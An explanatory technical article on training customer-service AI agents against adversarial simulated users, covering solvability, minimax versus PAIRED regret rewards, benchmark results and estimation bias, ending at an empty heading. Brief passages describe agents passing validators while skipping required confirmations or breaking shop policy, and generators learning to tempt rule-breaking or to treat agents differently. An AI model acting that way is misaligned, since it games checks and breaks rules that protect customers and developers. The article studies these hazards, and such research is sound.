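# Solvability and regret constraints on adversarial simulated users

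## Simulated users, hidden goals and what makes a request solvable

A simulated user is a program, usually a language model with written instructions, that plays the customer in a conversation with an AI agent. Developers use simulated users to test and train agents that do things for people, such as changing a flight, returning a parcel or booking a table. The agent alternates between answering the customer's messages and calling tools, which are small functions that read or change records in a database. Practising on real customers would be slow and expensive, and mistakes would affect real orders. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026), a survey of training environments, lists cost, safety risks and data privacy among the reasons for simulating.

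Most simulated users are polite and clear, which makes them easy for an agent to serve. Some developers therefore want an *adversarial user*, one they choose or train to make the agent fail, so that they can find weaknesses before real customers do. But a user who asks for something impossible makes every agent fail, which teaches the developer nothing about the agent. Developers therefore need a way to tell hard requests from impossible ones. A request is *solvable* if some agent that sees only what the agent in training sees can satisfy it reliably, within the rules and the turn limit.

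### From hidden goal to reward

The standard example of such a setting is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates customer-service conversations in an invented shop and an invented airline. The shop has 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders, and 115 of the benchmark's 165 tasks take place in it. Each task starts from an instruction that only the simulated user receives. This instruction is the *hidden goal*, which the agent has to find out by talking to the user. In one task, the user, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts.

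The agent has fifteen tools and a document of its own, the shop's policy. Seven tools change the database; the others look things up, do calculations or transfer the customer to a human. At each step the agent either sends a message or calls one tool. The user model receives only the messages, and replies to them. The conversation ends when the user model outputs a stop marker or the agent has taken 30 actions.

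The *validator* is the program that decides from the final state whether the agent met the hidden goal. In τ-bench, it compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and it searches the agent's messages for the figures the user wanted. The reward is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise, regardless of the steps the agent took. In the Mei Davis task, the agent must return the water bottle, make no other change to the database, and include the strings 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages.

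To turn this test into training, developers run many conversations and adjust the agent towards whatever earned reward. The agent in training is the *learner*. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, write the loop as two alternating draws. With $H_t$ for the conversation so far, the learner $\pi_\theta$ produces a response and the user $u$ produces the next message:

$$y_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim u(\cdot \mid c, H_t, y_t)$$

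Only the user receives the context $c$, which contains the hidden goal in a τ-bench task. Training changes the learner's parameters $\theta$ to raise the expected reward over whole conversations, while the user stays frozen.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained agents in this way on the retail tasks of τ²-bench. This successor to τ-bench adds 114 telecom tasks in which the user can also call tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). Their baseline algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), runs the same task several times and compares each conversation's reward with those of its group. Conversation $i$, with reward $R_i$, gets the advantage $(R_i - \mu)/(\sigma + \epsilon)$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Training then makes the moves of above-average conversations more likely.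 With a clear and cooperative user, the success rate of a four-billion-parameter model rose from 46.7 to 53.9 per cent. The agent learns only from this reward, which is 0 both when a request is unfair and when the agent bungles a fair one, so training cannot distinguish the two cases.

A reward of 1 also doesn't prove that the agent followed the policy. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires, and still leave the database in the correct final state. *SENTINEL* (2026), which trains on the τ²-bench retail domain, addresses one such violation by subtracting 0.5 from the reward when the agent changes a record before completing the required authentication. A request can therefore pass validation as solvable even if the only agents that solve it break the policy.

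### Reachability, disclosure, reliability

A little notation makes the definition of solvability exact. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, describe a task as $x = (g, s_0, V)$: the user's goal, the starting state of the database and the validator. Add the user program $u$, and let $\Pi$ be the set of agents that see only messages and tool results, keep the shop's rules and stop at the turn limit. The request is solvable at level $\rho$ if

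$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \Pr\big[V(s_T) = 1 \mid \pi, u, x\big] \ge \rho$$

where $s_T$ is the final state and $\rho$ is a threshold that the developer picks, say 0.75. Solvability therefore belongs to the whole package. Change the user's manner, the stock in the warehouse or the validator, and the same wish can pass from one side of the line to the other.

Nobody can compute that maximum over all possible agents. In practice people check parts of it, and the parts fail for different reasons.

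*Reachability* requires that some sequence of tool calls lead from the starting state to a state that the validator accepts. The exchange tool in τ-bench, for example, returns an error if the order has not arrived, if the new item is out of stock or belongs to another type of product, or if a gift card cannot cover the difference in price. A hidden goal that names a discontinued colour is unreachable. Reachability depends only on the database and the tools, so a developer can test for it without a conversation by executing the tool calls and checking the result.

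*Disclosure* concerns what the agent can find out. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) splits the hidden state of a τ-bench task into a database snapshot and the user's context, such as identity and preferences. The agent can read the database through tool calls, but it can learn the user's context only through messages. Every fact the agent needs must therefore be in a record it may read or in something the user will say if asked.

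Disclosure, in the sense used here, depends on what the user would say if asked, so a single transcript cannot always show whether the condition holds. Sharma and colleagues apply a closely related condition to finished conversations to separate the agent's failures from the user's. They list the items the agent must hear, and count a conversation as valid only if the user states, confirms or agrees to each item before the agent supplies it. Suppose a customer would have given the order number to anyone who asked, but the learner never asked and the number never came up. On a literal reading of the rule, the conversation is invalid, although the fault was the learner's.

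The agent also has to receive the facts the user gives. Bao and colleagues left the simulated customer unchanged but gave each sentence of its replies a 0.4 probability of being replaced with the word "inaudible". The simulator still had its own full text, so it continued as if the agent had heard everything. The four-billion-parameter agent's score fell from 53.9 to 41.2 per cent. The lost sentences make the task harder but mostly still solvable, since the agent can ask again. When the same researchers forked dialogues from their other benchmark at the point of loss, one well-placed request to repeat recovered far more than asking after every gap.

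*Reliability* requires a competent agent to succeed nearly every time, within the rules and the turn limit. The agent can fail simply because the conversation runs too long. A customer who gives one fact per message, and quibbles before each, may refuse nothing and still use up 30 actions. The agent can also fail by breaking a rule, because the tools enforce only some of the rules. In τ-bench, for instance, the airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, but the tool doesn't check for this, so the agent must. A single success is weak evidence of reliability because it may be luck.

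Reliable success implies reachability and disclosure, so strictly speaking it is the only condition a developer needs to check. It also takes the most work to check, since it requires many conversations with an agent good enough for its failures to be informative. Even then, the threshold is a matter of judgement. The best agent that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, gpt-4o, solved about 61 per cent of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving the same task in all eight of eight attempts was below 25 per cent. A developer who required eight successes out of eight from that agent would have discarded most of the tasks, even though people had written and checked them by hand.

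### Five customers and a pair of headphones

The example used from here on is an invented shop that follows the retail rules of τ-bench. The agent must first identify the customer, by email address or by name and postcode. It may exchange only delivered goods, only for another version of the same product, and only once per order. It must describe the change and get the customer's agreement before it acts. Five customers each want to exchange a pair of headphones for a pair in another colour.

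The success rates below are invented. One column shows the learner's rates, and the other shows those of a *reference agent*, a second agent whose success the developer takes as evidence that a request is solvable.

| Customer | Behaviour | Learner (invented) | Reference agent (invented) | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | States everything at the start | 0.9 | 0.95 | none |
| B | Gives the order number only when asked, and picks a colour after hearing the stock | 0.3 | 0.8 | none |
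| C | Never identifies the order | 0 | 0 | disclosure |
| D | Accepts only one of two colours and will not say which | 0.5 | 0.5 | disclosure, and through it reliability |
| E | Wants an exchange that the shop's rules forbid, and the validator expects it | 0, if it keeps the rules | 0, if it keeps the rules | reliability within the rules |

Customer B is the useful one. The learner fails because it does not ask for the order number, or settles on a colour before telling B what is in stock. An agent that asks for the number and tells B the stock before settling on a colour succeeds four times in five. Simulators that behave like B are easy to write. For example, the user prompt in *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, includes an instruction to reveal withheld details only when the assistant asks for them directly. B's colour preference has to be fixed beforehand, for example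 as black if it is in stock and blue otherwise, so that the validator has a single correct database to compare with.

For the request to be unsolvable, C must withhold the order number, the email address and the combination of name and postcode. If C withheld only the order number, an agent could ask for the email address, find the account and read the orders from it. The tools could carry out the exchange in one call, but C's refusals keep the agent from finding the order.

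D also withholds a needed fact, but the agent can guess it. D must say yes to whichever colour the agent proposes, since a no would reveal the answer, and the agent can't try again because only one exchange is allowed per order. Every agent, however skilled, therefore succeeds half the time. D shows why the definition includes the word "reliably". The benchmark literature distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Over four independent attempts, D has a pass@4 of 0.94 and a pass^4 of 0.06. A developer who checks only whether anyone has ever solved the task will accept D as solvable, even though no agent can solve it reliably.

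The policy forbids E's request. Suppose the headphones are on E's sister's account. The agent must decline requests that concern any other customer, but the exchange tool checks that the payment method belongs to the order's owner without checking who is in the conversation. E will supply every detail, and the call would go through. An agent that follows the policy therefore scores 0 while one that breaks it scores 1, which is why the table includes the qualification. If the shop had built the rule into the tool, E would violate reachability instead, and an agent that tried to break the policy would also score 0.

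E is unsolvable only because the validator requires an exchange. If the correct final state were an unchanged database, a polite refusal would earn the full reward. τ-bench has tasks like this. For example, when a passenger asks to change a basic economy flight, the agent should refuse and propose cancelling and rebooking. *STT-Arena* goes further by including tasks that the agent has no permissible way to complete. In these, a judging model passes the agent only if the agent recognises the block and tells the user.

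### Realistic users make unsolvable requests

Making a simulator more lifelike won't by itself keep it clear of C, D and E, because real customers behave in similar ways. Phan and colleagues identified 13 recurring behaviours in real conversations with assistants, including hidden evaluation criteria, requirements that shift gradually, and refusal to cooperate with clarifying questions. D has a hidden criterion, and C is a severe case of the uncooperative customer. Their simulator also deliberately makes infeasible requests, provided that each conflicts with a stated shop policy. These requests are similar to E, and real people do try to exchange items on a sister's account.

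A request can also be solvable but quite unlike anything a person would ask. For example, a customer might give the order number as an arithmetic problem. This withholds no information, and a competent agent will solve it every time.

The two properties also need different measurements. Measuring realism requires comparing simulated users with people. Phan and colleagues tested one agent, built on GPT-5.5, on τ-bench and changed only who played the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with real people and in 82.4 to 84.4 per cent with three frontier models. Two small models that had not been trained as assistants erred in the other direction, lowering the rate by 16.0 and 14.9 points. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also compares human and simulated users on τ-bench, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls simulated users unreliable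 proxies in its full title.

None of these figures measures solvability. When an agent fails with more than a third of real customers, some of the failures may be its own, and others may be conversations in which the customer never said what was needed. The success rate doesn't distinguish between them. A developer who tunes a simulator until the agent succeeds 63.6 per cent of the time will have matched the difficulty of real customers, including any conversations that no agent could have solved. That may be suitable for testing, but it is a hazard for an adversarial user, because an optimiser that looks for failures can easily find the unsolvable conversations.

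### Why a user paid only for failure drifts to the impossible

Unsolvable requests occur even when nobody is trying to create them. Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times with one agent and rechecked the instructions for tasks with zero or low success. Yet of the 40 failures they examined from their best agent, 4 still came from a typo or an ambiguity in the user's instruction.

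An optimiser finds such faults much faster. The simplest adversarial user is a *minimax adversary*, a task generator whose only reward is the learner's failure, with no test of solvability. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, write its reward as $-\mathbb{E}[U]$, where $U$ is the learner's return on the task. For the five customers, with the invented rates, the payments are:

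- A: −0.9
- D: −0.5
- B: −0.3
- C and E: 0, the highest payment there is

Suppose the user model starts by playing each of the five customers equally often, which gives an average reward of −0.34. Reinforcement learning makes it play customers with above-average rewards more often and those with below-average rewards less often. C and E, each with an advantage of 0.34, therefore become more common, while A and D become less common. B starts only 0.04 above average. As C and E take up more of the conversations, the average rises, and once it passes −0.3, B is below it. Training then makes the user model play B less often, even though B is the only customer with anything to teach.

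The problem gets worse as the learner improves. If it learns to handle B as well as the reference agent does, the adversary's reward for B drops from −0.3 to −0.8. The reward for C stays the same, because no amount of training can tell the learner which order C refers to. The reward for E also stays the same as long as the learner keeps the rules. Over time, the adversary therefore has less reason to make fair requests rather than impossible ones. This reward leaves out the reference agent's column, which distinguishes B from C and E. The idea behind *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return and the learner's, is to include that column.

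The measured cases of this drift come from outside conversation. Dennis and colleagues had an adversary build mazes square by square, placing the learner first, then the goal, then the walls. With the minimax reward, it built mazes whose goal the learner could not reach. They repeated the comparison with a simulated hopping robot, where the adversary applied extra torque to the joints. They first capped its strength at a tenth of the robot's own, then raised the cap to full strength over 300 rounds of training. After that, the learner's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

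Extending the point from mazes to simulated customers takes a fairly short argument, which relies only on the fact that some mazes are impossible. If anything, a simulated customer can make a task impossible more easily than a maze generator can, because it only has to withhold one necessary fact, while the generator has to block every route.

Language models already play games with the same incentive. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), a single model plays both a challenger, which writes queries to minimise the solver's reward, and the solver that answers them. Other designs limit which tasks are rewarded. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common reward of one minus the solve rate, given only for tasks that the solver gets right at least once but not every time. Under this rule, C and E would receive no reward, but D, with a solve rate of 0.5, would still receive a higher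 reward than A.

For simulated customers themselves, the closest measurement is indirect. Sharma and colleagues search for user behaviour that makes an agent fail, and they subtract a penalty whenever a judging model finds the conversation invalid. When they cut the penalty from 10 to 2, the agent's pass^4 fell from 0.420 to 0.340, and the share of conversations that were valid at the first attempt fell from 0.980 to 0.900. As expected, the weaker constraint led to more failures and more invalid conversations, but the evidence is weak. The part of the score that rewards failure spans only one point, so even a penalty of 2 ranks every invalid conversation below every valid one and removes the incentive to cheat that a minimax adversary has. On the fifty tasks that they normally use, the difference in validity would be four conversations.

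## Rewarding the user for the gap between two agents

The minimax reward favours customers C and E over B because it depends only on the learner's score. Alongside their minimax experiments, Dennis and colleagues proposed a remedy that has a second agent attempt every task and rewards the task generator for the difference between the two agents' scores. They called the method PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). They also coined the term *unsupervised environment design* for the wider problem of automatically generating training tasks that fit the current learner.

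### Three players and two scores

PAIRED has a generator, a learner and a reference agent. Dennis and colleagues call the learner the protagonist and the reference agent the antagonist, because the reference agent is on the generator's side. All three are neural networks that start out untrained. Write $\theta$ for the settings of a task, such as the position of every wall in a maze, and $U^{\theta}(\pi)$ for the return that an agent $\pi$ gets on it. With $\pi^A$ for the reference agent and $\pi^P$ for the learner, the regret is

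$$\text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi^P, \pi^A) = U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$$

Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The generator picks $\theta$, which fixes one task.
2. The learner makes several attempts at the task, and the reference agent makes several attempts at an identical copy.
3. The training program computes the regret from the two sets of returns.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator and the reference agent to raise the regret, and the learner to lower it.

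Neither agent can affect the other's return, so each can increase its own reward only by doing the task better. Dennis and colleagues also tried training both agents on the ordinary task reward and using regret only for the generator. Agents trained this way learned to solve mazes with longer routes, perhaps because the other agent's luck no longer added noise to their rewards.

If a wall cuts off the goal, both agents score zero and so does the generator. The generator earns a reward only when the reference agent beats the learner, which can't happen on an impossible task. Once the learner catches up on a task, the regret falls to zero and the generator has to find another.

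But the generator gets the same reward, zero, for an impossible maze as for one that both agents solve easily, so it learns to avoid impossible mazes only after finding mazes that give a higher reward. Dennis and colleagues encountered this problem with a second design, in which the generator filled in the grid square by square. The longest routes that agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, against about 15 with the usual design. They suspected that an untrained generator of the second kind produced so many impossible mazes that neither agent began to learn. They advise making sure that a generator acting at random already produces some feasible tasks. For simulated users, that would mean starting from ordinary, cooperative customers.

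The formula also only approximates strict regret, which compares the learner with the best possible agent for the task. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that strict regret is infeasible to compute because it requires an optimal policy for every task. Since a real reference agent may not be the best possible one, a regret of zero can mean that a fair request was too hard for both agents.

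### What the two theorems guarantee

Dennis and colleagues justify the choice of regret with decision theory. A developer who doesn't know which tasks an agent will meet, or how often, can choose between policies by several classical rules. Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats all tasks as equally likely and picks the policy with the best average, and training on random tasks corresponds to this rule. Wald's maximin rule picks the policy with the least bad worst case, as minimax training does. Savage's *minimax regret* picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

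$$\pi^* \in \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta} \Big[ \max_{\pi'} U^{\theta}(\pi') - U^{\theta}(\pi) \Big]$$

Two of their examples show how maximin and minimax regret differ. In the first example, there are two tasks, and no policy can succeed on the second. One policy scores 0 on both tasks, while another scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximin selects the first policy because its worst score is one point higher, so the impossible task determines the choice. Minimax regret selects the second policy because the impossible task gives it a regret of only 1, while the first policy has a regret of 100 on the solvable task.

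The second example has five tasks, and a score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 on every task. Five others each score 100 on four tasks and 0 on the remaining one, so their average is 80. The averaging rule picks one of those five, although each fails a task that the first policy solves. Minimax regret picks the first policy because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for the others.

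Theorem 1 generalises these examples. It has three conditions:

- Every achievable return is either a success, between $S_{min}$ and $S_{max}$, or a failure, between $F_{min}$ and $F_{max}$.
- The spread within each class is smaller than the gap $S_{min} - F_{max}$ between them.
- Some single policy succeeds on every task where success is possible.

Under these conditions, any minimax regret policy succeeds on every task where success is possible. The policy in the third condition always has a regret smaller than the gap, because it succeeds whenever the best policy does. A policy that fails a solvable task has a regret at least as large as the gap, so it can't have the smallest worst-case regret.

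Even with a reward of 1 or 0, as in τ-bench, the first two conditions may not hold, because $U$ is an expected return. If the simulated user's replies vary between runs, success rates can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose a developer counts a rate of 0.75 or more as success. The spread among failures is then smaller than the gap between failures and successes only if every failing rate is below 0.375. Customer D breaks this condition because every agent satisfies that customer half the time. The third condition can fail too. If two customers look the same to the agent but need different treatment, no single policy satisfies both, and some regret remains however long the learner trains.

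Theorem 2 connects the decision rule to the training procedure by giving sufficient conditions for the learner to play a minimax regret policy. It assumes that the three players have reached a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them can do better by changing only its own behaviour. It also assumes that the generator and the reference agent cannot increase the regret by changing the task and the reference policy together. Dennis and colleagues prove the theorem by treating the generator and the reference agent as one player whose gain is the learner's loss, then applying the standard minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games.

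If the generator and the reference agent don't coordinate, a weaker result holds. At equilibrium, the learner does at least as well as the reference agent on every task, since it could always copy the reference agent's policy. This guarantee is weak when the reference agent performs poorly. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* that training several networks against each other by gradient steps isn't guaranteed to reach equilibrium, and that the learner can stall if the reference agent stops improving. The theorems also describe only the learner at the end of training and don't limit how many impossible tasks the generator produces before then.

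### Why a reward for speed favours easy tasks

Regret can also push the generator towards the easiest task that the learner still fails. This depends on the task reward including a bonus for speed. In the mazes, an agent that reaches the goal at step $M$ out of a possible $T$ receives

$$R = 1 - 0.9 \cdot \frac{M}{T}$$

and an agent that never reaches it receives 0. Suppose that $T$ is 250 and the learner fails everything, while the reference agent always takes the shortest route. A maze with a 10-step route then has a regret of 0.96, and a maze with a 100-step route has a regret of 0.64. The generator earns more from the short one. Jaques and Dennis (2021), in *PAIRED*, use the same argument to explain why the method produces a curriculum: once the learner masters the short mazes, the generator has to move on to slightly longer ones.

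Customer-service rewards usually lack a bonus for taking fewer actions. τ-bench gives the same reward whether the agent took 6 actions or 26. Gur and colleagues showed in 2022 that if the reward is pass/fail and the generator can't build anything impossible, the best possible return is always the same, so maximising strict regret means minimising the learner's chance of success. In their example, the agent has to get from one end of a chain of states to the other. Its chance of doing so by random exploration shrinks exponentially as the chain grows, so the generator keeps making the chain longer. They conclude that this could slow learning even more than random tasks would. Using a real reference agent instead of the best possible return reduces the problem a little, because that agent also fails on very long chains and the regret there drops back to zero.

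A developer could restore the preference for easy requests by subtracting a penalty for each action. With the maze formula and τ-bench's limit of 30 actions, success after 6 actions would score 0.82 and success after 24 would score 0.28. But the penalty would also teach the learner to skip clarifying questions, and perhaps the confirmation that the shop's policy requires. It seems safer to apply the penalty only when computing the generator's reward, and to train both agents on the result without it. No published experiment with simulated users appears to have tested this.

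### Mazes and a hopping robot

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. The agents saw only the 5 by 5 patch in front of them, and the generator placed up to 50 walls. For comparison, the researchers trained other learners on random mazes and on the mazes of a minimax adversary. They then tested all the learners on mazes that none of them had seen, with five training runs per method and ten trials per run. The two hardest, which a person had designed, were called Labyrinth and Maze:

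| Training method | Labyrinth, trials solved | Maze, trials solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Random mazes | 0% | 0% |

With fifty trials in each cell, 18 per cent is nine successes, spread over only five separately trained learners. The methods differed much less on the easier tests. All of them did well on mazes that differed from the usual ones only in the number of walls, although the minimax learner was clearly worse with 50 walls.

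The researchers assessed solvability in the training mazes by tracking the length of the shortest route to the goal, which they counted as zero when no route existed. Under PAIRED this length kept growing during training, so the generator was building harder mazes that could still be solved. In the test with the hopping robot, both agents received the same extra torques. The limits on the minimax adversary and the PAIRED generator were removed on the same schedule. Without them, the minimax adversary drove the learner's reward to zero, but the PAIRED generator kept the task feasible. The PAIRED learner also coped better when the researchers changed the robot's mass and the friction of the ground.

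It is less certain whether PAIRED trains better agents than random mazes do. *JaxUED* (Coward, Beukman and Foerster, 2024) reimplemented several methods and ran each with ten random seeds. On its test mazes, PAIRED learners solved 61 per cent on average and learners trained on random mazes solved 69 per cent. When the training mazes were limited to 25 walls, the figures were 17 and 54 per cent. PAIRED received twice the usual number of training steps in these comparisons, because earlier studies had not counted the reference agent's practice towards the total. The paper also lists older results, which conflict. PAIRED learners solved 52 per cent against 62 per cent for random mazes in one code library, and 63 against 55 per cent in another.

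*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines why PAIRED does worse than its theory suggests. The generator gets a single reward after a long series of choices, so it is hard to tell which choices helped. It also tends to settle on a narrow set of designs too early. A third problem appeared in a car-racing game, where the first tracks exposed the learner's weaknesses so thoroughly that it never recovered. The generator then kept producing simple tracks, which the reference agent drove well, but after five million steps the learner still couldn't get round a circular one. Regret stayed high throughout. A task can thus be solvable and have high regret even when the learner is not in a position to learn from it. With several changes, including a bonus for variety and a term that made the learner imitate the reference agent,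 PAIRED matched or beat the best methods of the time.

### Filling in web forms

*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) is the early study closest to customer service. The agent received an instruction containing values such as a departure date and a destination airport, and had to type each value into the right box on a website it had never seen. Its reward was 1 for completing the task and −1 otherwise, with partial credit for correct boxes and a small penalty for each step. The generator built the training websites from 40 ready-made parts. Of these, 26 were relevant to the task, such as a box for a first name, and the rest were distractions, such as menus and footers.

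Plain PAIRED failed to learn here. Early in training, both agents did about equally badly, so the regret was close to zero and told the generator almost nothing. The researchers made two changes. First, they stopped assigning fixed roles to the two agents and counted whichever did better on a given website as the reference:

$$\text{Regret} = \max\{R^A, R^P\} - \tfrac{1}{2}(R^A + R^P)$$

The gap is half the absolute difference between the two agents' returns, so it is never negative and is positive whenever the returns differ. An added budget term encourages the generator to use few parts while the agents are struggling and more as they improve.

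They tested the agents on sites for logging in, entering an address, paying, booking a flight and shopping, each at four levels of difficulty. With both changes, the agents succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time at the easiest level. In their summary of the work, Jaques and Dennis report a success rate of 75 per cent, four times that of the strongest curriculum baseline.

In the 2022 follow-up, Gur and colleagues again compared plain PAIRED with an improved method, CoDE, which also combined a modified regret with a reward for suitable difficulty. Both methods used two agents, and the results are averages over five runs:

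| Test website | PAIRED | CoDE |
|---|---|---|
| Login | 20% | 92% |
| Address | 8% | 98% |
| Payment | 16% | 93% |
| Flight booking | 20% | 95% |
| Shopping | 6% | 95% |

The reward for difficulty accounts for much of this improvement. Without the regret objective, it was enough for easier tasks such as payment but not for more complicated ones. It also depends on the developer being able to measure difficulty by counting parts, and conversations have nothing as obvious to count.

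The web studies provide little evidence about impossible requests. Whenever the generator added a box to a form, the matching value automatically went into the agent's instruction. The agent therefore always had every fact it needed, as with customer A, who states everything at the start. Gur and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their generator cannot construct impossible tasks. Their results show that regret alone was a poor guide to difficulty on solvable tasks.

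The two lines of work also found different effects from removing fixed roles. Dennis and colleagues had tried this in the mazes, where it did worse than the original version. They attributed the drop to losing the coordination that Theorem 2 assumes between the generator and a fixed reference agent. On websites, removing fixed roles helped a great deal. A developer of simulated users has no good reason to expect one result more than the other.

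### Regret for simulated customers

No published training run appears to reward a simulated user for the gap between two agents. Phan and colleagues train their simulator on human conversations and on feedback from simulation tasks, then freeze it while the agent learns. *GenEnv* (2025) trains an environment simulator together with an agent, but rewards the simulator for keeping the agent's success rate near a target. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) restates PAIRED's regret for queries that a language model generates, but does not mention simulated customers. The rest of the argument about customers therefore extends the method without measurements to support it.

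In a maze, $\theta$ is a list of positions. For a simulated customer, it could include:

- the hidden goal, and the stock and orders in the database
- which facts the customer volunteers, which need a question, and which the customer never gives
- how many facts fit into one message, and how often the customer changes the subject
- how much of each reply reaches the agent, which Bao and colleagues varied

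If the generator can change the hidden goal, the validator has to change to match the new goal. Otherwise the generator can create customers like E by pairing a request with the wrong final state.

Both agents must then serve the same customer, so the developer restores the same database before each conversation and gives the user model the same instructions. The conversations will still differ because the customer responds to what each agent says, whereas the generator for the hopper chose its torques without looking at the robot. A user model that composes its replies as it goes could learn to recognise the two agents and be more helpful to the reference. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case of this kind, in which the generator seemed to tell the agents apart and pushed harder against the learner. The developer can make it harder for the user model to treat the agents differently by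 fixing the customer's instructions before either conversation begins and keeping the model that acts them out frozen.

With the invented success rates for the five headphone customers, the two rewards compare as follows:

| Customer | Learner | Reference agent | Reward for failure | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, states everything | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.9 | 0.05 |
| B, answers when asked | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.3 | **0.50** |
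| C, never identifies the order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, has a secret colour | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| E, wants a forbidden exchange | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the user model starts by playing all five equally often, its average regret reward is 0.11. B's reward is 0.39 above that average and the other four are below it, so training makes B more common and the others rarer. Under the failure reward, C and E became more common instead.

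As the learner gets better at asking for order numbers and checking stock, B's regret shrinks, reaching zero when the learner succeeds 80 per cent of the time. By then A might be the only one of the five customers that still gives the generator any reward, and the generator has to produce a new kind of customer.

E has zero regret because both agents follow the shop's rules. If only the reference agent broke them, the regret would be 1, twice that of B, and the generator would learn to produce customers who tempt agents into breaking the rules. To count E as unsolvable, the validator would then have to check for rule violations as well as checking the final database.

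### When the reference agent is only lucky

The regret column uses exact success rates, which a developer doesn't have. With a handful of attempts per customer, the regret has to be estimated. Dennis and colleagues take the reference agent's best return and the learner's average. For $n$ attempts each, Gur and colleagues write this out in the 2021 study as

$$\text{Regret} \approx \max_{i} R^A_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R^P_j$$

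Dennis and colleagues found that this reduced noise and rewarded the generator more accurately for difficult but solvable tasks. The choice makes sense in a maze because the walls don't move, so one successful run proves that a route exists. Counting the failures of a reference agent that is still learning would make it look too weak.

With customer D, one success proves much less, because the agent has to guess anew in each conversation. D's pass@4 is 0.94, so the reference agent's best return over four attempts averages 0.94, while the learner's mean return is 0.50. The generator therefore receives a reward of 0.94 − 0.50 = 0.44 for D, even though the two agents are equally good and neither can improve.

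B's reward is still higher at first, at 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70, but it falls as the learner improves, while D's stays the same. The next table shows the expected estimate for different numbers of attempts, including for B once the learner's success rate reaches 0.6.

| Attempts per agent | B at the start | B later on | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
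| 8 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

With four attempts, once the learner succeeds with B about 56 per cent of the time, the generator receives a higher reward for D, a customer nobody can serve reliably, than for B, whom the learner can still learn from. Exact regret would have kept B ahead until the learner matched the reference agent.

D is just one case of a general bias. If both agents succeed with probability $p$, the expected estimate is

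$$\big[1-(1-p)^n\big] - p$$

which is above zero for any uncertain task when $n$ is at least 2. For four attempts it peaks at 0.47, when both agents succeed about 37 per cent of the time. Making more attempts doesn't help. As $n$ grows, the first term approaches 1 for every task that the reference agent can solve at all, so the estimate approaches one minus the learner's success rate. That is the minimax reward plus a constant, withheld only from tasks that the reference agent never solves. *CompassPlay* describes almost the same rule for a single solver.

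Too few attempts cause the opposite error. Suppose an ideal agent could always satisfy some difficult customer, but the current reference agent succeeds one time in twenty. Four attempts will include a success only 19 per cent of the time, so the estimate will usually be zero for a fair request. Mead and colleagues make a similar criticism of a related score that also relies on the best return so far. They argue that it needs enough attempts to come close to the optimal return, and that a high return is unlikely on the most challenging tasks. A developer who adds attempts to catch fair but difficult requests will also raise D's reward.

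Comparing the two agents' averages removes the bias, so D's expected reward is zero and B's is 0.50. *SPADE* (2026) uses this difference of means, but replaces the second agent with a copy of the learner that has a hint. Gur and colleagues (2022) take the highest average return of any agent and subtract the average over all agents. Luck still raises the reward because they pick the best agent after seeing the results, but with two agents and four attempts each, D's expected reward drops from 0.44 to 0.14.

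Setting negative regrets to zero, as Dennis and colleagues did in their best maze runs, brings back some of the bias even with plain averages. D's lucky batches count in full and its unlucky batches count as zero, so the average is again 0.14 with four attempts per agent.

Averages over a few conversations are noisy. With four conversations per agent, the difference between the two averages for D has a standard deviation of 0.35, so a single batch can easily make D look as good as B. The errors cancel out over many updates if the generator keeps producing D, but a developer who wants to accept or reject customers one at a time can't wait for that. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 takes 50 conversations with each agent, or 100 per proposed customer.

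## How the two-agent gap stops measuring fairness

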